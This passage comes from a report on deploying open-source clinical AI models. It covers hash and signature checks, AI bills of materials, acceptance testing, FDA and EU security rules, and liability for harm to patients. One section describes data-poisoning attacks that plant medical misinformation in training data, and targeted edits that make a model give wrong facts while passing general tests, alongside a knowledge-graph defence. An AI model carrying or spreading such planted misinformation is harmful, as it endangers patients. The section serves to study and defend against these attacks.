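The documentation may not show whether a copy matches the original either. The reposted card lists Google as the author, which is correct for the model but doesn't show who uploaded the copy or whether they changed anything. The card's sample code downloads the model from Google's own repository, so if the technician used that code to test the copy, he would be testing Google's original instead. Another repository, under a different name, includes Google's *MedGemma model card* for version 1.0.0, from July 2025. Both repositories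 may contain exactly what Google released, and people have good reasons to repost models.

### Hashes

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash, and changing a single weight would give a completely different result. A hospital can record the hash of every file it tests and have its server recalculate the hashes each time it loads the model. *ASCENT* (2026), a study of language models outside medicine, used this approach, and its software stopped if a file didn't match.

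The researchers also recorded the exact revision of each model they downloaded. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains that this is important because a general model name may point to a newer version after an update, so a system's behavior can change even if nobody has changed its code.

A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one whose hash the hospital recorded, but not that the hospital recorded the right file. If the technician copies the hash from the download page, a match shows only that the file arrived intact, because anyone able to replace the file could probably replace the hash too. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the prompt, code or settings, so the hospital needs to record those separately.

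Hashes can't directly link a compressed copy to Google's original, because compression changes the file. An outsider could repeat the compression and compare the results, but only if they knew enough about how it was first done. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. The researchers then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the information in the model cards, they could recreate one. When they also had a compiler setting and the precision of each layer, they recreated seven on a common type of processor.

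A different hash doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. In one comparison, changing the compiler setting altered the file but changed the model's score on a standard, non-medical text prediction test by 0.06%. A hospital that needs a compressed model can avoid much of this uncertainty by downloading Google's original, compressing it and keeping a record of each step, though it would still have to test the result.

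### Signatures

To sign a model, the publisher lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The publisher usually signs with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature from Google would show that whoever controlled Google's key had signed those exact files.

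If the person who compressed MedGemma signed the copy, the signature would show only that this person had published it. Liu and Tsai point out that it wouldn't show that the copy was faithful to the original. A signature also doesn't show that a model is safe for patients, because a publisher can validly sign a model that misses half of all fractures. FDA's guidance document *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) similarly says that cryptographic authentication schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity".

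Shared tools for signing models are recent. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented a common signature format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used this format for all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, has worked with Google's Kaggle platform on a prototype that automatically signs models when their authors upload them.

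Signatures were extremely rare before this. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted 2.02 million changes to Hugging Face repositories in 2023. About 1,240 of them were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't determine what was wrong with the others, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one. There seems to be no newer count for AI models.

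### Inventories and records of origin

A *software bill of materials* is an inventory of a program's components and their versions. If researchers find a security fault in a library that opens X-ray files, a hospital with these inventories can quickly search for every program that uses the library. An inventory may be incomplete, and it doesn't prove that the components are safe or that the program gives correct answers.

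An ordinary software inventory may list the library that runs a model without identifying the model's weights or training data. An *AI bill of materials* is meant to include them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to create these inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The inventories averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. The tool found a license for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%.

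Some of the missing information may exist in a form the tool couldn't read. For example, it found no statement of intended use for any model, but the sample included MedGemma, whose card refers readers to a section on intended use. A hospital employee who read the cards would probably find more.

The hospital also needs a record of where the weights came from, including the original model, each person or company that changed it, and the data and tools they used. Many publishers don't provide one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models declared a base model and 7.1% declared training datasets. Erfan and colleagues found that a much higher share, 39%, declared training datasets, probably in part because they left out rarely downloaded models.

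Researchers are developing ways to infer whether one model descends from another, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers can also put an identifying pattern in the weights, but making such patterns survive later changes is an unsolved problem. Even a complete and truthful record of origin wouldn't show that the training data were accurate.

### Misinformation in the training data

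In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in The Pile, a large text collection that developers use to train language models. They altered text about some medical concepts and left text about others unchanged for comparison. Even a small amount of misinformation could produce a model that endangered patients, according to a US government summary with the same title (AHRQ PSNet, 2025).

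Hashes and signatures wouldn't reveal this problem, because the errors are already in the model when its publisher signs it. General medical tests might miss it too. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered a model to give particular wrong facts, and its performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same.

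Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. If a model recommended a drug for a disease and the graph didn't link the two, a filter would flag the claim. The filter caught most of the harmful content in their tests. It can catch errors whatever their cause, including facts the model invented. But it can check only the kinds of relationships in the graph, so it might flag a new treatment by mistake, and it wouldn't detect that an answer had left out an important diagnosis.

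### A local acceptance test

An *acceptance test* runs the installed configuration on cases whose answers the hospital already knows. Of these checks, only this one measures how well the model works. For the X-ray program, the team could use 400 images not used in training, including 100 with a confirmed pneumothorax. It could add children's X-rays and side views to see whether the program rejects them. The team should set the pass marks beforehand and use the same prompt and settings as in routine work. Turning off random sampling, as one of Google's code examples does, makes the results easier to repeat.

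To find out what compression has changed, the team could borrow a larger computer and run Google's original on the same images. The results for the 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax might look like this:

| | Copy detects it | Copy misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Original detects it | 82 | 8 |
| Original misses it | 2 | 8 |

The original detects 90 and the copy 84. But the two disagree on only 10 X-rays, with the original detecting eight that the copy misses and the copy detecting two that the original misses. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The team can't be sure that the copy is worse, but it has no good reason to treat the two as equivalent. It could test more cases and examine the eight X-rays the copy missed to see whether it tends to miss small pneumothoraces.

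Passing the test shows that this configuration worked on these cases, but the test may miss rare errors. Even if the program makes no serious mistakes in 300 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 1 in 100. The test also can't show that patients benefit, and it doesn't replace authorization. The hospital should repeat the test after changing any part of the configuration, even if the weights' hash still matches.

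### What the law requires

In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for anyone who seeks authorization for a "cyber device" through 510(k), De Novo, premarket approval or two less common routes. A cyber device includes software validated, installed or authorized by the applicant, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, so a USB port can be enough. The applicant must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device secure, and provide a software bill of materials that includes open-source components.

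The FDA's current guidance, issued on February 3, 2026, adds nonbinding recommendations. Devices should refuse updates that fail cryptographic authentication and should check that software is authentic before running it. Manufacturers should give users an up-to-date, machine-readable inventory and explain how to download authorized versions. A hospital that buys a cleared product can therefore ask its manufacturer for much of the information that a third-party download may lack.

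These US rules cover security, while other device rules cover diagnostic accuracy. The FDA lists a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged as an example of a change that is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. A retrained model could therefore miss more fractures without raising new security concerns.

In the EU, the MDR requires manufacturers to protect their software against unauthorized access and to give each device a unique identifier. If a change affects the software's performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data, the manufacturer must assign a new device identifier. For minor changes, such as bug fixes and security patches, the manufacturer changes only the part of the unique identifier that specifies the version. A hospital can compare the identifier with the manufacturer's records, but a match doesn't prove that nobody has altered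 the files. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against manipulation of training data.

All these duties fall on manufacturers and providers, so a model published only for research may come with no signature, inventory, identifier or promise of security updates. An EU hospital that adopts such a model as an in-house device must meet the MDR's relevant security requirements itself. In the United States, section 524B applies only when someone seeks authorization, so it doesn't cover a hospital that uses an unauthorized model on patients without applying, though the hospital may be violating other device rules.

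## Who is liable when open-source clinical AI harms a patient

Regulators can penalize a company or order a product off the market, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to sue. No court in the United States or the European Union appears to have ruled on harm from an open-source clinical AI model, so the likely outcomes have to be worked out from general liability rules and from cases about other products.

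Suppose a 70-year-old woman falls and hits her head. Her CT scan shows a thin layer of blood between the brain and the skull, but the hospital's AI tool reports no bleeding. The emergency doctor accepts this and sends her home without waiting for a radiologist. The bleed grows overnight, and she permanently loses her speech. The tool contains a free model that a university group published with a notice that it was for research use. Either a company built the tool and sold it to the hospital, or the hospital's own team built it.

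| Party | What it owed the patient | What she would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| University group | At most, reasonable care | The group should have foreseen clinical use and was careless |
| Company | A reasonably safe product | The product had a defect |
| Hospital | Competent treatment, and care in choosing and overseeing its equipment | The hospital failed to test or supervise the tool |
| Doctor | The care of a reasonably competent doctor | Such a doctor would have found the bleed or waited for the radiologist |

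She also has to prove that the mistake caused her injury. If experts agree that she had only a 40% chance of keeping her speech even with immediate treatment, she can't show that the delay probably caused her to lose it. Some US states let patients recover damages for the lost chance itself, as Massachusetts has done since *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

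The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It lists software as a product, whereas the 1985 directive left unclear whether software counted. The new directive, as corrected in May 2026, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The old rules still cover a tool first sold in 2025, although a substantial modification can make it a new product under the new rules.

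#### When a company sold the tool

A company that builds a university's free model into its product is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model. The preamble to the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) states that a patient can hold the company liable for such a component, but not those who supplied it outside a commercial activity. The patient therefore doesn't need to find out whether the fault was in the university's model or the company's own code.

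The patient must prove that the tool was defective, and one missed bleed may not be enough. A tool that finds 95 of 100 bleeds will miss five even when it works as its maker described. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. A tool that warns of bleeding resembles a smoke alarm, but no court has yet decided how far the law should treat the two alike.

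The directive makes proof easier by letting a court presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to produce
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction, for instance if the tool reported "no bleeding" on a scan that had failed to load
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

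In the last situation, the court can also presume that the defect caused the harm. To show that proof is too difficult, a patient who sues over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The second presumption could matter if the company sold the tool without a CE mark. Her argument would be strongest if the company had skipped the clinical evaluation, which might have revealed that the tool missed thin bleeds. A missing address on the label wouldn't help her. A CE mark is not a defense in itself. Compliance with the law protects the company from liability only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect.

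An earlier patient's case might also help a patient prove a defect. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a series of pacemakers had an abnormally high risk of failure, a court could treat every pacemaker in the series as defective. The new directive's preamble takes the same approach. Copies of one software version are identical, so proof of a defect at one hospital might help a patient at another if she can show that both hospitals ran that version.

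The doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient, though the company may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A contract can't exclude the company's liability to her. A warning that the tool "may miss some bleeds" wouldn't make a defective product safe.

#### When the publisher is protected

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software in an open repository or contributing code does not by itself count as putting it on the market. The directive does apply if the publisher supplies the software commercially, for example in exchange for payment or for personal data that the publisher uses for more than the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

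A company that publishes a model has a weaker claim to this protection. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a business's own website would qualify, because the business context probably outweighs the fact that the tool is free. The license also matters, because the preamble describes free and open-source software as software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Google's terms for MedGemma restrict some uses, but Google could still argue that model weights are not a finished product.

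A separate exclusion covers "the mere source code of software", which the preamble treats as information. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, repeats this exclusion in its guidance to manufacturers. The exclusion may protect someone who publishes only source code, but it is unclear whether it extends to model weights, which a computer can run but a person can't read.

Publishers can still be sued for negligence, because the directive leaves claims based on fault to national law. The woman would have to show that the university group owed her a duty of care even though it had warned against clinical use.

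#### When the hospital used the free version directly

If the hospital ran the university's program unchanged, she has no clear claim under the directive. She could sue the hospital and the doctor for negligent treatment, which is also the most likely route under Chinese law, but she would have to prove fault without the directive's presumptions. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier, then withdrew it in 2025. National law may help somewhat. German courts, for example, presume that a hospital didn't take a necessary medical measure if the patient's record omits it.

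A hospital that builds its own tool around the free model may be treated differently, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The directive also covers a product's first use in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. Its preamble mentions medical devices as products that may be used without first being sold, and it includes products made for publicly funded services. The Leipzig hospital needs no CE mark for an in-house device like LAMPE, but it could be liable without fault if a version it put into service after December 8 had a defect that injured a patient.

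It is uncertain how much work a hospital must do on a downloaded program before it becomes the hospital's own product. Retraining the model and writing a new interface would probably be enough, while connecting an unchanged program to the image archive might not be. MDCG's guidance on in-house devices and Article 16 of the MDR address similar questions, but the liability directive has its own definitions, and courts might not follow the guidance or Article 16.

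#### Which countries have adopted it

The directive works through national laws, which member states had to bring into force by December 9, 2026. At least four states had adopted theirs by early December. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August 17, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated). Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27. Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4, according to Januschewsky.

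Other countries may have transposed the directive since August. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed 13 states with no significant public progress as of June, including France, Spain and Poland. Lithuania was on that list and adopted its law within two months.

In a country that misses the deadline, the woman might be able to use the directive against a public hospital, but generally not against a private company. In *Marshall* (1986), a case about a British health authority, the Court of Justice held that people can rely on sufficiently clear provisions of a directive against a public body but not against a private one.

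The national laws also differ. Most of the published bills let a company avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficult proof, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill as introduced, explicitly protects the maker of a noncommercial open-source component.

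### Negligence and product liability in the United States

US liability law is mostly state law, so the woman's chances would depend partly on where she lived. Since January 2026, for example, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

#### The doctor and the hospital

*Malpractice* is negligence by a professional. The woman would usually need an expert witness to testify that a competent emergency doctor would have noticed the bleed or waited for the radiologist. If so, the doctor couldn't excuse himself by blaming the software. If the bleed was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, her malpractice claim would probably fail. Her lawyers would have a better argument if the doctor knew the tool was for research only.

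A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and sometimes for its own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital must use reasonable care to maintain safe and adequate equipment. An injured patient could argue that a hospital breaches this duty by installing a model without testing it on scans from its own machines. The patient would still need evidence that a reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

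#### The company and the publisher

A *product liability* claim against the company could allege a defective design or an inadequate warning. For a design claim, many states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. She might show that a lower alarm threshold would have caught her bleed. The company might reply that a lower threshold would also have produced so many false alarms that doctors would have ignored them.

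Her lawyers might first have to convince the court that software is a product, because US courts disagree about this:

- *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned two people who relied on a mushroom guide and ate poisonous mushrooms. The appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be.
- *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a formula that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. The appeals court held that it was not a product under state law, partly because its developer didn't distribute it commercially.
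- *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) concerned hospital software through which a doctor had tried to order continuous oxygen monitoring. The patient suffered brain damage, and the appeals court revived his family's claims about the software's design.
- *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. A judge allowed product liability claims to proceed as far as they were about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

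The last two decisions let the claims continue without finding anyone liable. They suggest that a company selling a bleed detector can't count on escaping product liability just because its product is software. The university group is much better protected. Strict product liability generally applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products, and the *Rodgers* decision supports treating a noncommercial release differently. Patients could still sue the group for negligence, but the research-use notice would make it harder to show that the group owed them a duty.

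#### What an "as is" clause can exclude

Open-source licenses usually disclaim all warranties and liability for damage. These terms can stop a hospital from demanding a refund or suing the publisher over the model's inaccuracy. They generally can't bar a patient's own claim for negligence or product liability, because the patient never agreed to the license. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let a carmaker use its warranty disclaimer against a buyer's wife, who was injured when the steering failed.

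A hospital may not be able to avoid liability for harm from open-source clinical AI by asking patients to sign a waiver. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court struck down a hospital admission form that released the hospital from liability for negligence.

The clause can still determine who ultimately pays. If the hospital pays the woman $5 million, it may be unable to recover any of that money from the publisher. Under Google's terms for MedGemma, the hospital might even have to cover Google's costs.

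#### What authorization changes

Authorization protects some manufacturers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety, because the FDA has already approved its specific design. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed such claims over a device that reached the market through 510(k). Most authorized AI products also come through 510(k), so a patient can usually sue their makers.

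Clearance may not help the company at trial. In *Cisson v. C. R. Bard*, a 2016 case about surgical mesh, an appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to keep evidence of 510(k) clearance from the jury. The judge had reasoned that clearance shows a device is equivalent to an older one but is little evidence that it is safe.

If the tool had no authorization, the woman couldn't sue to enforce federal device law, because only the government can do that. Some state courts might accept the violation as evidence of negligence. She would still have to show that the violation caused her injury, for instance by showing that the testing needed for an FDA application would have revealed that the model missed thin bleeds.

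### Whether developers or clinicians should be responsible

In October 2026, responding to an August discussion paper from the FDA, groups representing health care providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA could give companies more testing and monitoring duties, but state courts and legislatures mostly decide who pays an injured patient.

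The providers' argument is convincing for a finished product. In the example, the company chose the alarm threshold, knows which scanners it used for testing and can collect complaints from every customer. An emergency doctor can't repeat that work during a shift, and the tool saves him little time if he has to examine every scan as though it didn't exist.

Businesses have put more emphasis on the clinician's role. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for rules centered on clinician oversight, patient safety and practicality. The Chamber's members include device makers, model developers and health systems, which may have different interests in a lawsuit. Oversight is also separate from liability, since a doctor can have a duty to check an output without having to pay for a defect that he couldn't have noticed.

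Volunteers who publish free code can't take on the duties that providers want to give companies. A doctoral student who posts a model has no sales revenue to pay for insurance and can't recall the copies that hospitals have downloaded. A single damages award for a patient's lifetime care could bankrupt her. Facing that risk, she would probably stop publishing rather than pay for a clinical study, and researchers would lose a useful model. EU lawmakers cited this concern for research and innovation when they excluded noncommercial open-source software.

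Volunteers may rarely face such lawsuits. The Johner Institute advises developers that they are more likely to be sued when the violation is obvious, the product is economically important and they have money. By those criteria, a lawyer would usually pursue the hospital first. But even a small risk of bankruptcy can deter people who earn nothing from their work.

This defense of volunteers doesn't cover every free model. Google and DeepSeek have far more money and expertise than most hospitals. It would be reasonable to expect such companies to warn users about known faults, even if they can't foresee every clinical use.

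Whoever puts the free model into patient care is best placed to bear the remaining responsibility. A hospital decides which patients the tool will affect, can test it on its own scans, can switch it off and already carries insurance. If it has to pay for missed bleeds, it has a reason to test the model or to buy a product whose manufacturer has tested it. A small hospital may have nobody qualified to evaluate a model, which is a good reason for it to buy an authorized product. That lack of expertise does little to justify making a volunteer responsible for a use she advised against.

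### When nobody records the harm

Assigning responsibility accomplishes little if nobody notices a pattern of errors. Suppose five hospitals use the same authorized product, and each sends home a patient whose bleed was missed. Each hospital might blame its own doctor. If all five complain to the manufacturer, its staff can see that the scans came from the same type of scanner, and they have a duty to investigate. If the hospitals had downloaded a free model instead, no one would be responsible for collecting the complaints.

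Even the systems for authorized devices have serious gaps. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues reviewed 20 regulators' databases as of May 2025. Most of the databases didn't label devices that use AI. Approvals, injuries and recalls were typically in separate databases, often with different search terms. A researcher or lawyer looking for reports of earlier missed bleeds could easily overlook a relevant one.

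Harm involving an unauthorized tool may go unreported. US hospitals' duty to report device-related deaths can apply to unauthorized software, but staff who think of the tool as research software might not realize this. A report without a manufacturer or product code would also be hard to match with other reports. US law generally bars patients from using a hospital's device report as evidence in a private lawsuit. Their lawyers can usually demand a manufacturer's complaint records, but a free model may have none.

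The woman may never learn that software analyzed her scan. If she does, she needs to know which version ran, what it reported and whether the doctor saw the result before sending her home. An EU court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, but that won't help if the hospital kept no log. Under the new directive, a court must presume a product defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. The AI Act will require such logging for high-risk systems from August 2028. The presumption wouldn't apply if the directive excluded the free program.

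Hospitals could keep most of the necessary evidence by storing with each scan the model's hash, its output and the time the doctor opened the result. These records could also protect the doctor, for example by showing that the result appeared only after the doctor had made a decision.
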